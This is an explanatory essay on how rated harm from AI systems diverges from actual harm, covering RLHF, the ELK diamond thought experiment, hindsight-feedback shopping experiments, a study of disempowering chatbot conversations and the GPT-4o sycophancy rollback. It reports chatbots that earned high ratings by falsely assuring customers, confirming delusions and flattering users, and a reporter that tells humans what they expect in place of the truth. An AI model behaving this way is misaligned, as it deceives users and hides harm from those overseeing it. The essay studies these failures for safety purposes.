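# Apparent, rated and actual harm: where they come apart for AI systems

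## What are apparent, rated and actual harm?

An AI system does harm when it leaves someone worse off. Developers rarely observe this directly, so they rely mostly on people or other AI models to rate how harmful a system's outputs and actions seem. They train the system on these ratings and use further ratings to decide whether it is safe to release. The ratings are usually a good guide to the actual harm, but when they aren't, a system may learn to avoid what people object to and still hurt them.

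*Apparent harm* is how harmful an output or action looks to someone who sees it at the time and doesn't investigate further. *Rated harm* is the label or score that a rater records and that training or evaluation then uses. The rater can be a paid contractor, another AI model, or a user who clicks a thumbs-down. *Actual harm* is how much worse off the output or action leaves people than they would otherwise have been, whether or not anyone notices. Apparent and rated harm are usually the same, but they can differ when a rater looks something up before answering, follows a written guideline against her first impression, or clicks the wrong button. *Human-simulated harm* is a model's prediction of what a person would judge to be harmful.

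Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to tidy a shared folder, and the assistant permanently deletes a colleague's only copies of her wedding photographs. The worker sees the empty folder, is appalled and clicks thumbs-down. Apparent, rated and actual harm are all high, and a model that had learned to predict such clicks would have predicted this one.

Now suppose a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. The answer is calm, well laid out, and three times too high. On a scale from 0 to 10 it looks like a 0 to the father. A rater gives it a 2, because her guideline asks for a line about calling a doctor and the answer has none. The toddler spends three nights in hospital, which most people would put at 7 or 8. A model that predicts this rater well will produce a human-simulated harm of 2. (The example needs a scale. With only "harmful" and "harmless"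 to choose from, at least two of the three quantities must agree.)

A *divergence* is a case in which two of the quantities differ. It is either *missed harm*, which looks harmless or is rated harmless but does damage, or a *false alarm*, which looks harmful or is rated harmful but does no damage.

### Worse off than what?

The definition of actual harm above follows the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy. Carlson (2018) gives the standard wording, in which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it.

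Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this sentence into a formula. They compare the action taken, $a$, with a *default action*, $\bar a$, which might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard practice. Let $x$ stand for the circumstances, $y$ for the outcome that occurred, and $U$ for utility, that is, how well off the person is. The harm is then

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

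where $y^*$ runs over the outcomes that the default action might have had for this same person, given what in fact happened to her. For each such outcome one notes how much better off she would have been, counts zero if she would have been no better off, and averages by probability. Benefit, $b$, is the mirror image. Averaged over the outcomes an action may have, the two add up to a difference in expected utility:

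$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]$$

So the difference in expected utility is the benefit minus the harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, which is 30 percentage points better than no treatment. But treatment 1 harms no one, while treatment 2 saves 40 patients in 100 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, but doctors prefer treatment 1. For designers who share that preference, the paper proposes an objective that subtracts an extra penalty in proportion to the harm.

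### When the harm would have happened anyway

The best-known difficulty for the account is *pre-emption*. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's theft, so the account as stated implies that Alice did not harm him, which is hard to accept. The same difficulty arises if a chatbot gives a stalker his victim's address when he would otherwise have found it a minute later on the first page of a search engine.

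Richens and colleagues deal with Alice's case by separating two causal routes. Her theft took Bob's clubs, and it also stopped Eve from stealing them. The *direct* harm is measured with Eve's actual behaviour held fixed. She stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have his clubs, and the direct harm is one set of clubs. The *total* harm is zero, because Eve would have stolen the clubs if Alice had not. They do not think either figure is correct in general. Total harm seems right for a developer who wants to know whether releasing a chatbot made the world worse. But if the search company reasons the same way, and assumes the chatbot would have given out the address anyway, the total harm is zero for both the chatbot and the search engine, even though the stalker has the address.

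Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, prefer a default level of well-being to a default action. They say an act harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, one can hold parts of the actual story fixed, much as with Eve above. The default level separates harming from failing to benefit. Leaving no tip makes a waiter worse off than tipping would, in both Paris and Chicago. But the waiter's normal income depends on tips only in the United States, so Beckers and colleagues find it natural to speak of harm only there. They also point out a weakness in default actions. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug, the formula returns zero harm because the doctor took the default action.

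Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, with 8 seconds to impact. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the software steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, he would have been injured much more severely. Under the plain counterfactual account, this is not harm. Beckers and colleagues count it as harm, provided the default is an uninjured Bob, but not as what they call strict harm, because the alternative was worse. Bob disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle and back. If "alert Bob" is among the options and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The formal analysis does not settle who is right, but it shows that the dispute is over the list of options the manufacturer built in.

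Philosophers have not agreed on how to repair the counterfactual account. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that a recent proposal by Daniel Immerman fails when an agent performs several actions at once. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, raises a newer and more fundamental objection. Counterfactual accounts get most standard cases wrong, it argues, because in most of them it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he would not. The probabilistic formula may soften this problem, since it uses only the likelihood of each alternative outcome, but those probabilities must be well defined, which is close to what Wingårdh disputes. The counterfactual account remains usable for measuring what AI systems do, so long as anyone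 who quotes a figure for harm also states the baseline.

### From a judgement to a training signal

None of this enters the training of an AI system directly. What enters is the rating, and it does so in stages.

First a rater looks at an output, or more often at two outputs for the same request, and records a judgement. Then developers train a *reward model* on many such judgements, so that it can predict what a rater would record for an output that no rater has seen. With pairs, the usual method gives each output a score $r$ and adjusts the scores until

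$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. In the last stage the model in training produces a large number of new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

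Actual harm can affect the result only through the first stage, and only as far as the rater's judgement reflects it. If a rater gives the paracetamol answer a mild rating, the reward model learns to score such answers mildly, and training does not discourage the model from giving them. A *hindsight rating*, which a rater gives after learning what the output led to, would make the score reflect more of the actual harm.

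The last stage also changes how much damage an error can do. A reward model that is wrong about a few outputs in a hundred does little damage if it only grades them. But once an algorithm searches for the highest-scoring outputs, it may find some that score well by mistake.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. It can operate many devices in the building, in combinations too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People watch forecast videos and say whether they like them. A second model learns to predict these verdicts, and a search then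 picks the actions whose forecast videos should please people most.

Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the video looks just as good. The predictor forecast that video correctly, so the information that someone tampered with the camera must be somewhere in its computation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about how to train a *reporter*, an extra component attached to the predictor, to reveal this information by answering questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

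A reporter trained on easy cases, where people can be certain of the answer, may not answer correctly in hard ones, because two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who watched the video would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a summary of a contest for solutions, compares the two in a pair of worlds with identical camera images. Where the diamond is safe, both reporters answer "Yes". Where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, the direct translator answers "No", but the human simulator still answers "Yes".

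If the question is about harm instead of the diamond, the direct translator reports actual harm, while the human simulator reports the harm it predicts a human would see. In easy cases, nobody can tell the two apart by their answers.

Christiano and colleagues present the thought experiment as a worst-case exercise. They assume that both the predictor and the people reason with tidy networks of probabilities, and they grant that a real model will be messier. They claim only that training might find the human simulator and that nobody has an argument to rule this out. The contest drew 197 proposals but produced no such argument. For each of the main families of ideas, the Alignment Research Center could describe a reporter that would defeat it. One family, for example, would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same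 answer in cases where the direct translator gives two different ones. But a reporter can satisfy that criterion by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers arbitrarily.

### A thousand labelled cases

Mistakes in the labels matter even when they are few. Suppose raters label 1,000 cases as harmful or harmless, and 980 of those labels are correct about actual harm. Training rewards a learner for each label it reproduces, including the 20 that are wrong.

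| Learner | All 1,000 cases, original labels | The 20 mismatched cases removed | The 20 cases relabelled with actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ratings | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
| Follows actual harm | 980 | 980 | 1,000 |

With the original labels, the learner that follows actual harm loses 20 points on cases it judges correctly, so training favours the other learner. If a developer finds and removes the 20 mislabelled cases, the two learners tie at 980. This is better, but the outcome then depends on other influences on training, such as which rule is simpler to compute. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that any mistake by the human labellers favours the human simulator over the other reporter, and that without mistakes the two reporters score the same. Only the labels in the last column favour the learner that follows actual harm, and filling in that column requires knowing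 the actual harm in the cases the raters got wrong.

The example assumes that the raters' 20 mistakes follow a pattern, such as always passing a wrong dose in a confident paragraph. A learner can score 1,000 only if they do. If the mistakes were random, no general rule could predict them, and a learner that simulated a typical rater would also score about 980. The concern is therefore the number of *systematic* mistakes, which cannot be worked out from a rater accuracy of 98%. The arithmetic also does not settle which quantity real models end up following, so that has to be tested by experiment.

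### The possible patterns

If each quantity is simply yes or no, there are eight combinations.

| Looks harmful | Rated harmful | Does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An assistant deletes a colleague's only copies of her photographs, and the user clicks thumbs-down. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A nurse asks which drug combinations are lethal, so as to avoid them. The rater marks the answer as dangerous. |
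| Yes | No | Yes | A chatbot mocks a user's stammer. The rater dislikes it, but her guideline covers only illegal content. The user is miserable for a week. |
| Yes | No | No | A novelist asks for a gruesome murder scene. The guideline permits fiction, and the rater passes it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A chatbot gives the father the wrong dose of paracetamol. The rater is a pharmacist and checks the figure, but the toddler has already had it. |
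| No | Yes | No | A programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, and an AI rater reacts to the word "kill". |
| No | No | Yes | A chatbot gives the wrong dose, and the rater does not check it. |
| No | No | No | A cook asks for eight ounces in grams and gets the right figure. |

Most everyday cases belong in the top and bottom rows. Of the six rows between them, three are false alarms and three are missed harm. The pharmacist's row shows that an accurate rating does not undo damage, though it does give training the right signal. The row below the programmer's is the troublesome one, because the harm is neither apparent at a glance nor recorded in the label. Finding such cases requires information about actual harm from another source.

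### Four ways of estimating actual harm

Researchers can get at actual harm by four main routes, and each leaves something out.

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who uses a system and who gets the default instead. The two groups would otherwise have had similar average outcomes, so the gap between their averages estimates the difference in expected utility. A trial cannot split this net figure into benefit and harm. In the two-treatment example, a trial would report 50% recovery without treatment and 80% with either drug. Since 20% of treated patients died, the drug killed at most 20%, and possibly none. The true figures were 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, and the trial data fit both. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) reaches a related result about AI systems themselves. An observer who sees a system's decisions and their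 consequences can work out a range for how much harm the system believes those decisions cause, but not the exact amount. Trials also miss effects on people outside both groups and anything that happens after the last measurement. They can miss rare harm too. If a system injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users will contain no injury about nine times out of ten.

*Follow-up of outcomes* means going back to particular cases to find out what happened next. This is how an investigator would learn that the toddler was in hospital. It shows the outcome but not how the same person would have fared otherwise, which nobody can observe. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, while one who dies after treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated, but follow-up records both as deaths after treatment. Investigators can compare users of the system with similar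 people who did not use it, but the two groups often differ in unrecorded ways.

An *audit of aggregates* looks for patterns across many decisions, for example whether a lending system turns down one group of applicants more often than another. It can reveal harm that no single case would show. It cannot show which of the refused applicants should have had the loan, and it can find a disparity only between groups that someone recorded. Its results also depend on what auditors choose to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers that claim to test AI systems against ethical principles. Of these measures, 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while only 25% assess the interaction between users and output. Many have little connection to where people experience the harm, and many lack a threshold at which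 a developer should act. The papers date from early 2024 or before, so the proportions may have changed, but an audit built from such measures may measure actual harm no better than a careful rater does.

*Incident records* collect reports of harm that has already occurred. They cost little and can cover kinds of harm that nobody planned to study. A case enters the record only if someone notices the damage, connects it with an AI system and reports it, so the records over-represent harm that is easy to see. The doctor who treats the toddler will write "paracetamol overdose" in the notes, and unless the father mentions the chatbot, the case won't be reported as harm from an AI system. The records also don't show how many people used the system, so forty reports could mean forty injuries among a thousand users or among a hundred million.

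## What happens when the harm comes after the rating?

When the father in the paracetamol example read the chatbot's answer, nothing had happened yet. If he had clicked thumbs-up then, he would have been guessing how the advice would turn out, based mostly on the answer itself.

Most ratings of advice are forecasts like this one. The value of advice depends on what people do with it and how that turns out, but they usually rate it before they find out. Random errors in these forecasts would do little damage, but the errors become systematic when the adviser can influence the forecast. A system trained on such ratings can raise its score by giving advice that works out better, or by leading people to expect more from the advice it gives. Raising expectations is often easier. A chatbot can recommend a better television only if the shop has one, but it can describe any television as better than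 it is. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever descriptions people rated highly.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this argument into symbols. A user talks to an AI system and then acts. Let $z$ be her state of mind at the end of the conversation, including everything she now believes, and let $s$ be the true state of the world. $EU(s,z)$ is how well things go for her on average if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. Slightly simplified, her *foresight value* is

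$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is the probability she herself gives to each state of the world. This is how well she expects things to go. The *hindsight value* is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where the probabilities $P^W$ come from a *world model*, a predictor of outcomes that has not seen the conversation. Her state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what she does. In the first it also determines what world she imagines doing it in, which is why a misleading adviser can raise the foresight value.

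Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and, based on the chatbot's information, the shop's only television has a 30% chance of having one. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a television 0. If the chatbot tells her the chance is 30%, she leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it assures her that the screen is 8K and she is 95% convinced, she buys. Her foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and her hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training on foresight therefore rewards the false assurance, while training on hindsight penalises it.

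Liang and colleagues stress that the world model can be inaccurate, and can even be the AI system's own, because the chatbot cannot change its predictions by what it tells the customer. They are right that the chatbot cannot make the world model's errors worse, but an existing error can still misdirect training. If the world model put the chance of an 8K screen at 40%, the false assurance would still score below 0, but at 60% it would score 0.2 and training would favour it. Similarly, a world model with no information about a drug's effect on the liver will simulate healthy patients.

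The length of hindsight matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees $N$ steps of consequences comes arbitrarily close to one who sees them all, if $N$ is large enough. Later consequences can make up at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of everything at stake, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each step is a month, a year of hindsight leaves out at most 25% when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but up to 88% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who care about the distant future and for harm that takes years to appear.

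### Chatbots in a simulated shop

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built simulated shops with ten kinds of product. In each conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features marked as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot had the full list, and the customer had to ask it about one essential requirement. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, was used for the customers, the raters and the world model. The chatbots in training were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

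In ordinary RLHF, the customer compared two conversations straight after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, she learned whether her purchase met her requirement before comparing them. Liang and colleagues scored the result by *true utility*, which was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought an unsuitable product. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price at which she could have met her requirement, divided by the price she paid.

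After ordinary RLHF, Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below 0, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Measured against buying nothing, the chatbot did substantial harm. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed a similar pattern.

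The training method also made a difference. Direct preference optimisation fits a model to a fixed set of recorded comparisons, with no separate reward model. With immediate ratings, it led to a utility of −0.51, which is bad but better than the −0.71 from RLHF with a reward model. One would expect RLHF to do worse because it searches for high-scoring outputs.

Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each received a shopping task and questioned a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, whose answers were prepared in advance. Half used the version trained with ordinary RLHF and half used the hindsight version. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

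| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them by asking customers at the time of purchase would have found no reason to prefer either. But the chatbot trained on immediate ratings left people worse off than if they had bought nothing, and buyers wanted to return most of what it had sold them. Liang and colleagues found that higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility among users of the hindsight chatbot, but they found no significant correlation among users of the other. It seems that training on immediate ratings can also make them a less reliable measure of how well customers fare.

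This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but only in a setting that strongly favored it. The participants had no other source of information about the products, spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, and learned the truth moments later. Most advice that does lasting damage isn't like this. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. The chatbots were small, and larger models trained on many kinds of feedback may behave differently.

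In one of their failed examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the \$950 one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks. By the paper's formula her utility was 0.81, because she could have paid \$180 less, but nothing she later learned would have told her so. Hindsight, like any follow-up of outcomes, doesn't reveal how the alternatives would have turned out.

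### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Users also often rate chatbots outside the laboratory, where they discuss more serious matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work for Anthropic.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or it might write her a letter to the council that doesn't express her view.

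A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses this control.

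Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
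| Value-judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. (Anthropic's summary puts the first figure at about 9.5%.)

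Typically, the assistant confirmed a user's suspicion or theory rather than inventing a falsehood. The user asked for confirmation, got it, sometimes in capital letters, and then built on it. In cases involving value judgements, the assistant often called the user's partner toxic or manipulative, and the partner had no way to rate the response. In cases involving actions, the assistant wrote complete messages to lovers and relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

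Sharma and colleagues also recorded four circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. Severe emotional attachment to the assistant appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. The more pronounced these were, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential.

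These rates are based on the ratings of an AI model that reads one conversation and cannot check the facts, so they don't measure actual harm. If a woman writes that her husband follows her to work and the assistant agrees that this is stalking, the grade depends on a guess about whether she is right. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. For reality distortion, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones, so confusing those two levels could change the severe rate considerably.

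The study's closest measure of actual harm is *actualised* disempowerment, where the conversation contains signs that something went wrong. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, there were signs that a user had done something their own values didn't support, typically sending a message the assistant drafted and then regretting it. The study detected no actualised cases for value judgements in the December sample. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to return to the same conversation and mention it. The grader's mistakes could also make the figures too high or too low.

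### What users thought of these conversations

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time but keeps rated ones longer. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just that people who discuss relationships give more thumbs-up.

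Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, the share of thumbs-up was well below average when the signs involved value judgements or actions. It remained above average for reality distortion, where people had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it.

This result is less comparable than it seems to the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping study. Sharma and colleagues identified regretted actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and users who write "it wasn't me" about a message they sent are unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified adopted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. Part of the result therefore comes from how the cases were selected. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and people who click either thumb may differ from those who don't.

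Even with better data, the exception for false beliefs would be hard to avoid. A user who quarrels with her sister over a message she sent can see the damage and its likely cause. But if she has wrongly concluded that her sister is spying on her, she sees the quarrel as proof that she was right, and may still rate the advice as excellent after living with the consequences for months. To correct that rating, a developer would have to show her the facts and persuade her that they are true.

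### Is it getting worse?

Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the rise and cannot choose between them. People discussed high-risk subjects more often, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the shift in subjects cannot explain all of the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more abrupt. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

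Another possibility is that the assistant got better at other things. Suppose that of 100 rated conversations, 40 are complaints about mistakes and 5 have disempowerment potential. If better models cut the complaints to 10 and nothing else changes, 5 of the remaining 70 conversations have that potential. The rate rises from 5% to about 7%, although no conversation has become more dangerous. The December sample of ordinary conversations covers only one week, so it can't show which explanation is right.

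### Whether the preference reaches the reward model

Users' preference for such answers matters more if training passes it on to models. To test whether it does, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond 32 times to each of 360 invented conversations, chosen as likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the answers. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer from samples of increasing size. The larger the sample, the more the winning answer reflects the reward model's preferences.

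The share of disempowering answers among the winners hardly changed. It would have risen if the reward model had fully learned the preference shown in users' thumbs ratings, and fallen if the model had reliably selected against disempowerment. The result is somewhat reassuring about one reward model on one set of artificial conversations, but training with this model would not have removed the behaviour.

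The examples also show that an answer can be rated as potentially disempowering and still be unlikely to cause harm. In one, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Two answers both say to keep it off. The reward model gave 1.246 to the one with firm instructions and 0.559 to the one that added that the parent knows the child best. The grader labelled the first as disempowering. It is hard to see how that answer would leave anyone worse off, and a parent in the middle of a tantrum may well have good reason to prefer it. Sharma and colleagues also found that their grader was noisy and sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

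### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described a case in which it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, with bad results. It finished releasing the update to its model GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was too agreeable. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

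OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent it. The results of its standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

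That trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users favour agreeable answers when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a model trained partly on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The shopping study's immediate ratings failed as a check in the same way.

However, the case provides only limited evidence about what caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and it did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It also gave no count of people harmed, so the case documents a change in behaviour that could cause harm.

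In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. If it can measure that satisfaction, the change should help with advice that people come to regret. It would help users less if they still believe something false, since they may stay satisfied indefinitely.

### Endoscopists who work without the software again

The harms discussed so far come from bad answers. Harm can also build up from using a system whose answers are all good, and rating each answer would miss that harm, even with perfect hindsight.

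In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor rating the software after each examination would have good reason to rate it highly, even knowing how every one of those patients fared later. But if doctors lose the habit of searching for themselves, the harm falls on a patient they later examine without the software. They miss that patient's adenoma, and the patient may develop cancer years afterwards.

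The main evidence for such a loss of skill is a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. In examinations without the software, adenoma detection fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using it routinely to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some or all of the drop. Sánchez treats findings from such studies as hypotheses to test further, and concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting the effect is. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment published in 2026, also advises caution.

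A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested the question more directly. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

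| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the software was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, after adjusting for differences between doctors and, where relevant, patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep some of the gain, but they found no clear evidence of that.

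The trial makes it less likely that a short period of use does serious damage, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, the lower end corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%, so the data are consistent with no loss and with a loss of about five percentage points. Each doctor did between 69 and 312 examinations with the software, which may be too few to lose a habit. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. The count excluded growths under 5 millimetres, so it could not have shown a decline in the doctors' ability to spot them.

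Beginners may even benefit from training with computer-aided detection. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later work of six endoscopists and report better quality measures among those who had trained with the software. With only six doctors, one or two unusually good trainees could produce such a difference.

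Detection rates are also only an indirect measure of patients' outcomes. Higher adenoma detection is associated with fewer later cancers and deaths, but the growths that software helps doctors find are often small, and finding them may prevent fewer cancers than finding the average adenoma. Large studies now under way, such as ACCEPT, may show whether higher detection with AI leads to fewer cancers and deaths. Until they do, nobody can say how many cancers a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% would cause.

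## What happens when harm is spread thinly or shows only in statistics?

Nobody in the examination room could have seen the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fall, because each examination either found an adenoma or didn't, and most found none in both periods. The drop became visible only when researchers counted results across many examinations. A rater who judges one output at a time has the same difficulty, even if the harm is immediate and she has unlimited time.

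A system can cause this kind of harm in three ways. It can harm a great many people very slightly. It can harm a few people seriously, but so rarely that a rater is unlikely to see a case. Or it can treat one group a little worse than another, which nobody can detect from a single decision.

### A thousand imperceptible shocks

If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and each is slightly too long and wastes two seconds of its reader's time, together they waste more than six years of people's time every day. A rater would be unlikely to call two wasted seconds a harm, and she may be right.

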